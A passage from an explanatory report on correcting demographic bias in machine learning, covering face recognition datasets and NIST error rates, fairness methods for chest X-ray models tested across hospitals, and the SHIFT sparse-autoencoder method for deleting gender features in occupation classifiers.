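| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29% |

The first two results are what a developer would hope for. The pneumonia gap narrowed only because the model got worse for white patients, which is known as levelling down. For consolidation, the model became clearly worse for both groups, which the headline figure of a 29% reduction does not show.

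The benefits were also much smaller with a more accurate model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. For four of the nine conditions, the best mix of patients according to the metric was the one already in the data, so nothing changed. Pneumothorax had the largest gap, with an AUC of 0.82 for white patients and 0.74 for Black patients, and using the mix selected with the metric left the figures at 0.81 and 0.74. The clearest gain was for pneumonia, where the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.78 for Black patients without falling for white patients.

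A third test, on predicting deaths among participants in a national health survey, reduced the gap by up to 80%. But under the published rule, the reported values of 7.0 for white participants and 6.6 for Black participants should have led the researchers to collect more data from white people, and they did the opposite. The two values may have been swapped in print. Even so, it would be premature to plan an expensive collection around this metric alone.

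"Collection" in these experiments also meant drawing more records from existing public datasets. Nobody had to recruit a patient or ask for consent.

### The costs of collecting faces

Outside an experiment, someone has to find the people, photograph them or obtain their pictures, and label the images. Buolamwini and Gebru used three annotators and a dermatologist to label 1,270 portraits, and a training set can be hundreds of times larger. Medical labels cost even more because they require clinical expertise.

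IBM collected faces from the internet, the quickest source. Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018) describes how IBM researchers annotated images with attributes such as hair colour and facial hair, and used location tags to get a mix of countries. IBM also planned to release 36,000 images spread equally across ethnicities, sexes and ages. In early 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a large annotated dataset that VentureBeat's *IBM releases Diversity in Faces, a dataset of over 1 million annotations* presents as an effort to reduce bias in face recognition.

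The photographs came from the image-sharing site Flickr, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. In March 2019, NBC News reported that companies were scraping millions of online photographs without consent. IBM could point to the licences, but the copyright holder grants these, usually the photographer, and the person in the picture may never have heard of them. Raji and Buolamwini later objected that even the people who uploaded the pictures could not have consented to this use, because they had no way to anticipate it.

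Raji told Quartz (*Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*, 2020) that face recognition is more dangerous than many other uses of AI because it relies on sensitive data that are easy to obtain and that identify people. A company cannot remove the identifying part of a face and still train on it. The loss of privacy also falls mainly on the people the correction is supposed to help, since the company lacks pictures of them. Gulamali and colleagues raise a similar concern about collecting more medical data from groups that have historical reasons to distrust researchers. A developer can recruit and pay volunteers, which addresses consent but is slower and more expensive.

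Those people may not want more accurate software if its main customer is the police. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law.

### Recognising a person is a different task

Classifying sex is a form of face analysis. Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes face analysis from face recognition, which identifies who is in an image. Recognition software calculates a similarity score for two photographs and treats them as a match if the score is above a cut-off. A false negative occurs when the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people. A company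 can fix its sex classifier without changing how often recognition software makes either error.

In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and were often highest for African American women. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the differences had shrunk by a 2022 follow-up, although it was hard to say by how much.

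The many ways to summarise the differences are part of the difficulty. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results were last updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm's cut-off to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then calculates the false match rate separately for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and compares the worst group's rate with the best group's and with two kinds of average. It pairs people of the same sex, age band and region, who are harder to tell apart than two people chosen at random.

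NIST traces false negatives and false positives to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. They become more common when a camera underexposes dark skin, or when nobody adjusts it for someone very tall or short, so better cameras and lighting are a more direct remedy than retraining. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when the software gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. Having too few training photographs of that group can cause this, so adding more is a plausible correction.

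Small differences in the false positive rate matter more when police compare one photograph with a whole database. Suppose the database holds 1,000 people from the suspect's demographic group, but not the suspect. At three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is about 3%. For a group with ten times that rate, it is about 26%. This calculation treats the search as 1,000 independent comparisons, and NIST cautions that some search algorithms work differently.

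The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of March 2026, false matches had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. It attributes the arrests partly to higher error rates for some groups and partly to how people use the software. In one case, the identification of Christopher Gatlin was based on a grainy photograph.

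## Chest X-ray models: balanced sampling and constraints tested in other hospitals

Hospitals often buy image models from developers that trained them on another hospital's patients, so a fairness correction has to work on people unlike those in the training data. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The FDA did not require developers to test such models at outside hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether corrections made with one hospital's data still work at others.

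A chest X-ray model gives each image a score for a finding, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and scores above a cut-off count as positive. Some models instead predict "no finding", meaning the image looks healthy. Yang and colleagues focused on missed illness, so they compared groups' false negative rates for diseases and their false positive rates for "no finding", where a false positive means the model has labelled a sick patient healthy.

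### Probing a model's internal features

The inputs to an X-ray model are pixels rather than variables like income or district, and the model forms its own features from them in successive layers. In DenseNet-121, the network that Yang and colleagues used, the last layer before the prediction represents each image as 1,024 unnamed numbers. Probing tests whether those numbers contain information about a protected attribute.

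1. The researcher trains the model to detect a disease in the ordinary way.
2. They freeze the model, so that further training cannot alter its features.
3. They run images of patients whose race, sex or age they know through the model and record the features.
4. They train a small second model, the probe, to predict the attribute from those features alone.
5. They measure the probe's AUC on new images.

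In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) probed models that detect two chest conditions. The probes predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.98 for both conditions, although nobody had trained the models to predict sex. Other models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do.

A high AUC shows that the information is present, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an enlarged heart, and a perfect model has a single internal feature that is 1 if the heart is enlarged and 0 otherwise. A probe can predict age from that feature with an AUC of 0.60, because an enlarged heart is more common in older patients. The model has no shortcut to remove, and without the feature it could not detect an enlarged heart. If 20% of patients in each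 age group had an enlarged heart, the AUC would fall to 0.5 without any change to the model.

A low AUC can also be misleading, because a simple probe may miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find. Parikh and colleagues trained five probes on each model and reported the best result, while Yang and colleagues used only logistic regression.

Yang and colleagues compared many models of the same disease and found that models whose features encoded more information about a patient's group tended to have larger error gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding" models, 0.71 for race in models of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and 0.59 for sex in models of pneumothorax. We would expect this pattern if the models used group membership as a shortcut. But a training setting that happened to increase both the encoding and the gap would produce the same correlation,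 so the comparison only suggests that they did.

### Grad-CAM heat maps

Probing shows what information the features contain, while Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image a certain pattern appears.

1. The software runs an image through the network and takes the score for, say, pneumonia.
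2. For each grid, it calculates how much the score would change if the grid's values rose slightly, averaged over all the cells. This average is the grid's weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results together and replaces negative values with zero.
4. It stretches the total to the size of the X-ray and colours it as a heat map.

Suppose one of two grids has a value of 2 over the left lung and a weight of 0.5, and the other has a value of 1 over the shoulder and a weight of 0.3. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a heat of 1.0 over the lung and 0.3 over the shoulder, so 77% of the heat lies inside the lungs.

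Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, calculated this percentage for a pneumonia model, using other software to outline the lungs. On average, 64.7% of the heat was inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, a difference of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4). The percentage was lowest for healthy women whom the model had wrongly flagged, at 42.0%, compared with 48.9% for the equivalent men. However, there were few such patients, and the interval for the difference included zero.

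Haupt and colleagues suggest that breast shadows, body shape or the edges of the image may have influenced the predictions for women. They did not test this, which would have required masking those regions and rerunning the model. The percentages also don't show that more than a third of each decision came from outside the lungs, because the grids are coarse enough for heat from a pattern in the lung to spread onto the ribs or diaphragm, and the researchers smoothed and sharpened the maps before measuring them. A heat map also shows only where a pattern was, so heat over a woman's lower lung could come from pneumonia or from breast tissue in front of it.

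### Resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial training

Yang and colleagues trained their main set of models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. The set had 3,456 models, one for each combination of four prediction tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 training configurations, and three random seeds. One of the six methods was ordinary training, and another averaged a model's weights over the course of training without using groups. The other four were resampling, GroupDRO, and two versions of adversarial training.

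Networks learn from small batches of images, so a developer can resample each batch. Haupt and colleagues filled every batch with equal numbers of men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it. These proportions stay the same throughout training, regardless of how well the model performs on each group.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It aims to minimise the error of whichever group currently has the highest error:

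minimise the largest of L₁(f), L₂(f), …, Lₖ(f)

where Lₖ(f) is the average error of model f on group k. In each round, the software measures every group's error, multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηL), rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the model using the weighted errors. The number η sets how fast the weights move. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have errors of 0.2 and 0.6. With η = 1, which is much larger than developers would use, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60 after one round. If the errors don't change, they become 0.31 and 0.69 after the next. The weights settle only when the groups' errors are equal, or when nearly all the weight is on the worst group.

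Adversarial training acts on the model's internal features instead. The developer attaches a second output to the network, which learns to predict the patient's group from the same features that the disease prediction uses. Between the features and this second output sits a gradient-reversal layer. Training works by calculating how each feature should change to reduce an error, and the layer reverses the sign of that calculation for the group prediction. The group output therefore gets better at using whatever group information is present, while the layers that form the features change to make its job harder. Those layers are in effect minimising

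L(disease) − λ × L(group)

where λ sets how much removing group information counts. Suppose that strengthening a feature slightly would reduce the disease error by 0.02 and the group error by 0.10. With λ = 0.45, the change has a benefit of 0.02 and a cost of 0.045, so training weakens the feature. If it reduced the disease error by 0.06, training would strengthen it, even though it reveals the patient's group. The two versions that Yang and colleagues tested go by the names DANN and CDANN. DANN removes group information from the features overall, and CDANN removes it separately among patients with the disease and patients without it.

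### Results at the home hospital

Ordinary training left large gaps on new images from the same hospital, up to 30 points between age groups. For cardiomegaly, the false negative rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100 differed by 20 points. Resampling reduced the gaps only in some cases, while GroupDRO and DANN could close them with little loss of AUC. Differences in how common a disease was in each group explained part of the original gaps, but significant gaps remained when the researchers balanced the test images for disease prevalence.

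Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller error gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Models with smaller error gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores, two other summaries of accuracy.

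The example of enlarged hearts shows why. Suppose a model gives a high score to 80% of patients who have the condition and 20% of those who don't, in both age groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have enlarged hearts, a high score means a 63% chance of the condition for an older patient and 31% for a younger one. A doctor who acted on the score without considering age would overtreat younger patients or undertreat older ones.

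Parikh and colleagues measured this drawback on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of X-rays. They removed half of the women's positive cases to widen the difference in base rates, then used a method that adjusts a model's features until the groups' distributions nearly match. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk is from the true rate.

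| Condition and training | AUC | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs), ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, sex information removed overall | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, removed within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly, sex information removed overall | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, removed within each outcome | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

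Removing the information within each outcome gave smaller gaps on both measures than removing it overall, with no difference in AUC. The overall method did much more damage in some of the tabular datasets. In a Dutch one, it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. The X-ray models may have avoided this partly because the removal was incomplete. Probes could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported success with such methods because those methods also removed only surplus group information and left the useful part.

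### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then ran the models on X-rays from five other collections: CheXpert, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante and one from Hanoi. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere. Fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race to 0.98 for effusion by age. The reversal in Amsterdam's welfare pilot may be another example of fairness lost under distribution shift.

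A gap can open at a new hospital even if the model had none at home, because the move may harm one group more than another. Yang and colleagues separate the two sources:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One model, trained at Stanford to predict "no finding", had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

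A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing one from home data alone. They first discarded any model whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then applied each rule to the rest and compared its choice with the model that proved fairest, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. The best rule was to choose the model whose features contained the least information about the attribute, as measured by the probe. It did better than the more obvious rule of choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. Of the training methods, DANN had the smallest gaps on outside data on average.

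The size of this advantage matters more than its p-value, which is below 10⁻⁹⁰. The test the researchers used could not produce so small a value from 42 combinations, so they appear to have applied it to 1,000 resamples of the same results. Trafton describes the adversarial models as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than models trained with methods like GroupDRO.

### When removing group information helps

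Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, offer a way to resolve the apparent conflict between a rule that favours models with little group information and the evidence that removing this information can do harm. They call a removal effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label in the test data. They assume an ideal learner, which keeps group information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data. Removing that information is harmless only if it does not also help in the test data. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only when the two datasets follow different distributions.

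Suppose a model is trained at a hospital with the enlarged-heart rates given above, 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. If the model can infer age, it will give a borderline image a higher score when the patient is old, which makes it more accurate at that hospital. At a new hospital where both rates are 20%, the same adjustment produces false alarms among older patients and missed cases among younger ones. A model without the age information avoids those errors, but would be less accurate if the new hospital's rates were also 30% and 10%.

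Jones and colleagues distinguish three reasons why group information can help to predict a label. A disease may be more common in one group, it may look different on an image, or doctors may label it differently. Removing group information among patients with the same outcome protects against changes in how common the disease is in each group. Parikh and colleagues proved that if only these disease rates change, a model that treats sick patients the same across groups, and likewise healthy patients, will continue to do so. When they simulated such a change, the equalised odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the difference in selection rates grew from 0.01 to 0.32 because one group now had more illness. The proof assumes that the disease looks the same as before. But a new hospital may have different scanners and patients, and Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences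 between sites in both images and disease rates.

An ideal learner is also a strong assumption. Real networks seem to keep more group information than they need, since Parikh and colleagues removed much of it and AUC fell by only about 0.01. This extra information is plausibly what the selection rule screens out.

### False alarms for women and men in pneumonia detection

Haupt and colleagues tested balanced sampling and adversarial training separately and together. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a public pneumonia competition, with a training set that was 57% male. They set aside 1,000 images for testing, 250 for each combination of sex and diagnosis. They averaged the predictions of five training runs. The table shows how much higher the AUC was for men than for women.

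| Training | Gap in AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.045 | 0.002 to 0.091 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.073 |
| Adversarial training | 0.003 | −0.044 to 0.049 |
| Both | 0.026 | −0.018 to 0.069 |

Adversarial training alone came closest to parity, and adding balanced sampling seems to have undone most of its effect. But the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. The researchers studied the combined version in detail because it had the highest overall AUC, 0.864 compared with 0.859 for ordinary training.

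| Errors per 250 patients | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 50 | 49 | 45 | 35 |

The gap in false alarms fell from 18 patients to 6 because women had four fewer false alarms and men had eight more. Raising the men's figure to 73, where the women's started, would have closed the gap completely without helping anyone. Narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group is called levelling down. It also narrowed the pneumonia gap in the AEquity experiments, and Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often has this effect. Readers can see it when a report gives each group's error rates before and after the correction, but not when it gives only the size of the gap.

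The corrected model flagged 278 men instead of 260, and 270 women instead of 273. Among men, it raised eight more false alarms but caught ten more cases of pneumonia, and the AUC hardly changed, from 0.882 to 0.878. The correction therefore narrowed the gap in false alarms while making them more common for men, but it widened the gap in missed cases from 5 patients to 14, because men were already better served and gained most. In an emergency department that uses the model to decide whom to examine first, men may be better off than before and women only marginally so. Where a positive result leads directly to antibiotics or admission, the smaller gap in false alarms may matter more.

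The gap in false positive rates between the sexes fell from 7.3 points (interval 0.6 to 14.5) before the correction to 2.5 points (interval −5.4 to 9.9) after it. The second interval contains the original gap. The gap in sensitivity (the true positive rate) rose from 2.0 to 5.6 points, and the intervals for both values include zero. Haupt and colleagues give no interval for the change in either gap, so it is uncertain whether the correction affected the balance between the sexes at all.

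Half the test patients had pneumonia, far more than in ordinary practice. If 5% of 1,000 women had pneumonia, the original model would correctly flag 40 women and wrongly flag about 277. The corrected model would wrongly flag about 262. The researchers did not test either model on another hospital's images.

### How often researchers test corrections elsewhere

Recent work on chest X-rays typically lacks an outside test. *SWiFT* (2025), a method that adjusts a trained network's weights, is an exception. It trains on MIMIC-CXR and evaluates the result on CheXpert and the collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). By contrast, *Stride-Net* (2026) leaves larger and more varied groups of patients to future work. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* reports smaller gaps in a heart failure model but calls for validation at several institutions. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN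 Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) uses only the NIH collection because of limited computing power.

Reviews of the wider medical literature show a similar pattern. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) appraised 16 studies published up to October 2024. Four had tested their method on independent data from other institutions or datasets, and none had evaluated it in clinical use. Only one of those four concerned a protected attribute of patients, skin colour, while the others dealt with other kinds of bias, such as differences in how laboratories stain tissue. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of fetal ultrasound. In 27 of them, researchers tested the model at another centre, where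 accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven checked for differences between groups of mothers, and none tested a correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after the developers had finalised the method.

Training on several hospitals' data from the start may work better than correcting a model trained at one hospital. The *Hybrid Vision Transformer* paper cites earlier work in which combining three large X-ray collections halved the gaps in true positive rates. It attributes the improvement to the diversity of the patients rather than the number of images. However, the combined data were both larger and more diverse, so that result alone cannot show which difference narrowed the gaps.

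### Setting the cut-off at each hospital

A hospital may not need to retrain a model to narrow a gap between patient groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models by combining nine existing image networks with simple classifiers for 13 findings. They gave each model one cut-off for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in separate validation data. They compared racial groups within the Boston and Stanford collections.

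No model's AUC differed by a statistically significant amount between racial groups at either hospital, but false positive rates did in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 28% of white patients without the finding and 13% of Hispanic patients without it, but caught 70% of cases in white patients and only 50% in Hispanic patients.

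This pattern appears when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores overall. If every score in group B is 0.1 lower than it would be in group A, a shared cut-off of 0.5 misses more of B's cases and causes fewer false alarms. A cut-off of 0.4 for group B would equalise both error rates without changing the model. The hospital would need to know each patient's group and have enough local images with known diagnoses to choose the cut-offs. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off before retraining, although they did not test separate cut-offs.

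Balancing the pretraining data did not reduce the difference in false positive rates in their experiments. The median difference was 9.6 points for networks pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial group and 8.9 points for networks pretrained on the natural mix. A network with random weights and no pretraining had a difference of 9.3 points, which is evidence against the idea that the gaps come mainly from shortcuts learned in pretraining. But the researchers balanced only the pretraining data, not the data for the final classifiers, so they did not test the kind of balanced sampling that Haupt and colleagues used.

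The absence of significant differences in AUC is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the median difference between the best and worst group in Boston was 0.060 and would have had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant. Still, Lotfinia and colleagues also found no significant sex difference in AUC or false positive rates in any of the 54 models they tested on the NIH collection, from which the pneumonia competition took its images. This is a reason to doubt how general the pneumonia study's original gap was, though the labels and training methods differed.

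Pooling hospitals can create an apparent racial gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, because the racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions. The same problem could affect Yang and colleagues' results for age and sex, since their main outside test merged all five collections, but not their results for race, which only one collection recorded.

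Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on that study, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate outside models on their own patients and, if they have enough data, train their own. A hospital evaluating a model should count patients, not images, because one patient may have many similar X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together.

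## Occupation classifiers: deleting gender features inside the network

The chest X-ray researchers showed that a model's internal features contained information about a patient's sex or age. But the features were unnamed numbers, so nobody could look at one and decide whether the model should be using it. Sparse autoencoders partly make this possible for language models. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used them to find and delete gender features in a model that predicts people's occupations.

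### The Bias in Bios task

Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset, contains short professional biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues kept only professors and nurses, and trained a classifier to predict occupation from the biographies in a subset where every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On this data, a classifier that detects women gets the same score as one that detects nurses. The researchers then tested their classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

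This is a worst case for most corrections. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, cannot help because the training data contain no records of male nurses to weight more heavily. A limit on the gap in error rates cannot help either, because measuring the error rate for male nurses requires examples of them.

The researchers built classifiers on two open language models, Pythia-70M and Google's much larger Gemma-2-2B. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The researchers averaged one layer's activations across all the tokens in each biography and trained a linear classifier on the average. For Gemma, they picked the layer whose classifier did worst on balanced data, to leave room for improvement.

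### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, because a concept such as "female" is usually spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Here x is the activation, and each v is a feature, or dictionary entry, which is a fixed direction in the space of activations. Each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly its feature is present, b is a constant, and ε is the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce. The Pythia autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. In the activations that pass between layers, an average of only 54 to 108 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

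Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. It trains on activations from ordinary text, about two billion tokens in this case, and minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the sum except ε. The first term is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

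Suppose an activation has two numbers, and words about women often produce (1, 1). Two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce it exactly with strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) also reproduces it exactly, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours one feature for the whole pattern.

People label each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One Pythia feature is active on words about women in biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. Another is active on "RN" and "nurse". On average, human raters scored the features that mattered most to the occupation classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36 for single neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers, so other people might find the features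 harder to label.

### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

1. Find the influential features. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if they set each feature to zero. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they use the slope of the error instead. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength lowers the error by 0.3, deleting it should add about 0.6. This step found 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
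2. Judge their relevance. A person inspects each feature and decides whether it should matter for the task. The researchers kept the nursing feature and rejected the one that promotes "husband". In total they rejected 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma.
3. Delete the rejected features by setting them to zero on every input.
4. Retrain, if necessary. The researchers retrained only the final linear classifier, on the same biased biographies. With most of the gender information gone, it has to rely on what remains.

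The method needs no gender labels and no biographies of male nurses. The table shows accuracy on the balanced set, with Pythia's result before Gemma's in each cell. The "gender" column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 67.7% | 87.4% / 81.9% | 24.4% / 18.2% |
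| Random features deleted | 61.8% / 67.3% | 87.5% / 82.3% | 24.4% / 18.0% |
| Neurons deleted, using balanced data | 75.5% / 65.1% | 73.2% / 84.3% | 41.5% / 5.6% |
| Twenty occupational keywords | 83.3% / 90.2% | 60.1% / 50.1% | 67.7% / 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 54.0% / 51.5% | 76.0% / 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 95.0% | 52.0% / 52.4% | 89.0% / 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 95.0% | 49.4% / 50.6% | 91.9% / 93.1% |

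SHIFT with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Because the four groups in the test set are the same size, we can also work out who gained from the first two columns. The original Pythia classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were about 95% and 91%. The groups that fit the stereotype lost four points and the others gained 66, so there was very little levelling down.

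Deletion alone did more damage in Gemma, where half of the worst-served group still got the wrong label. Retraining fixed this without bringing the bias back. Human selection worked about as well as an automatic rule that used the balanced data to pick the same number of features. In Pythia, both reached 88.5% accuracy, and the worst-served group did better with human selection. In Gemma, the automatic rule scored about five points higher.

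### Was the test too easy?

Biographies indicate gender largely through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". Other researchers later reran the Pythia experiment and deleted only 10 of the 55 rejected features, the ones that come directly after the model looks up each token, before it has combined any words. Without retraining, accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst-served group, nearly as high as after deleting all 55. Deleting the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

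They also tried removing pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, without using an autoencoder. A classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia then reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the group with the lowest accuracy, which matches SHIFT with retraining. The same method reached only 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. The keyword classifier in the table was another simple method that did well. It used only a biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and in Gemma it easily beat the version of SHIFT without retraining.

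A method that takes much less work would have solved this task, but that does not mean SHIFT fails. Deleting only the 45 deeper features raised accuracy by 22 points, so those features did carry gender information. Removing words requires knowing in advance which words to remove, whereas someone inspecting features might find a bias nobody had thought of. The experiment did not test that advantage, because the people judging the features had built the biased dataset and knew what to look for.

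The setting may also explain why deletion worked so much better here than in the FinRegLab credit models, where the remaining inputs still carried much of the deleted information. A biography without its gendered words contains fewer other clues to gender, and nurses and professors are easy to tell apart without knowing their gender.

### Erasing a direction instead

Linear concept erasure is an older way to remove gender from a network, and it requires nobody to read any features. The developer uses gender labels to find the direction in which women's and men's activations differ, then subtracts whatever part of each activation lies along it:

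x′ = x − (x · u)u

where u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. Some versions repeat this until no linear classifier can recover gender from what is left.

The result of deleting a gender direction depends on the data used to find it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for nursing language and one for female language. In the biased training set, women average (1, 1) and men average (0, 0), so the direction between them mixes gender with occupation. In a balanced set, women average (0.5, 1) and men average (0.5, 0), so the direction represents only gender.

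| | Original activation | Direction from biased data erased | Direction from balanced data erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Female professor | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The biased training set contains only female nurses and male professors. Erasure makes the two groups identical, so the classifier has nothing left to learn from. Marks and colleagues therefore class such methods among those that need data in which gender does not determine occupation. SHIFT instead uses a person's judgment that "nurse" is relevant and "husband" is not.

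Even with balanced data, a single direction may be too crude. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, studied CLIP, a model that matches text to images. They trained a classifier to predict occupation from CLIP's representation of a text, then tried to recover gender or race from the classifier's occupation scores alone. Their measure of separation is

D = 1 − (accuracy from occupation scores − chance) / (accuracy from the full representation − chance)

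D is 0.1 if gender can be guessed correctly 95% of the time from the occupation scores, 100% of the time from the full representation, and 50% of the time by chance. CLIP's representations scored as low as 0.05 to 0.15, even though the training data were balanced. Switching to autoencoder features multiplied the score by 1.7 to 2.6 for gender and by about 5.6 for race. But even 0.15 multiplied by 2.6 is only 0.39, so a feature that looks purely occupational may still reveal gender.

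Guimard and colleagues then weakened the features tied to bias and strengthened those tied to a query's content, using a scoring formula instead of a human reviewer. They report substantially better accuracy for the worst-served groups, which methods that erase a direction had helped little.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

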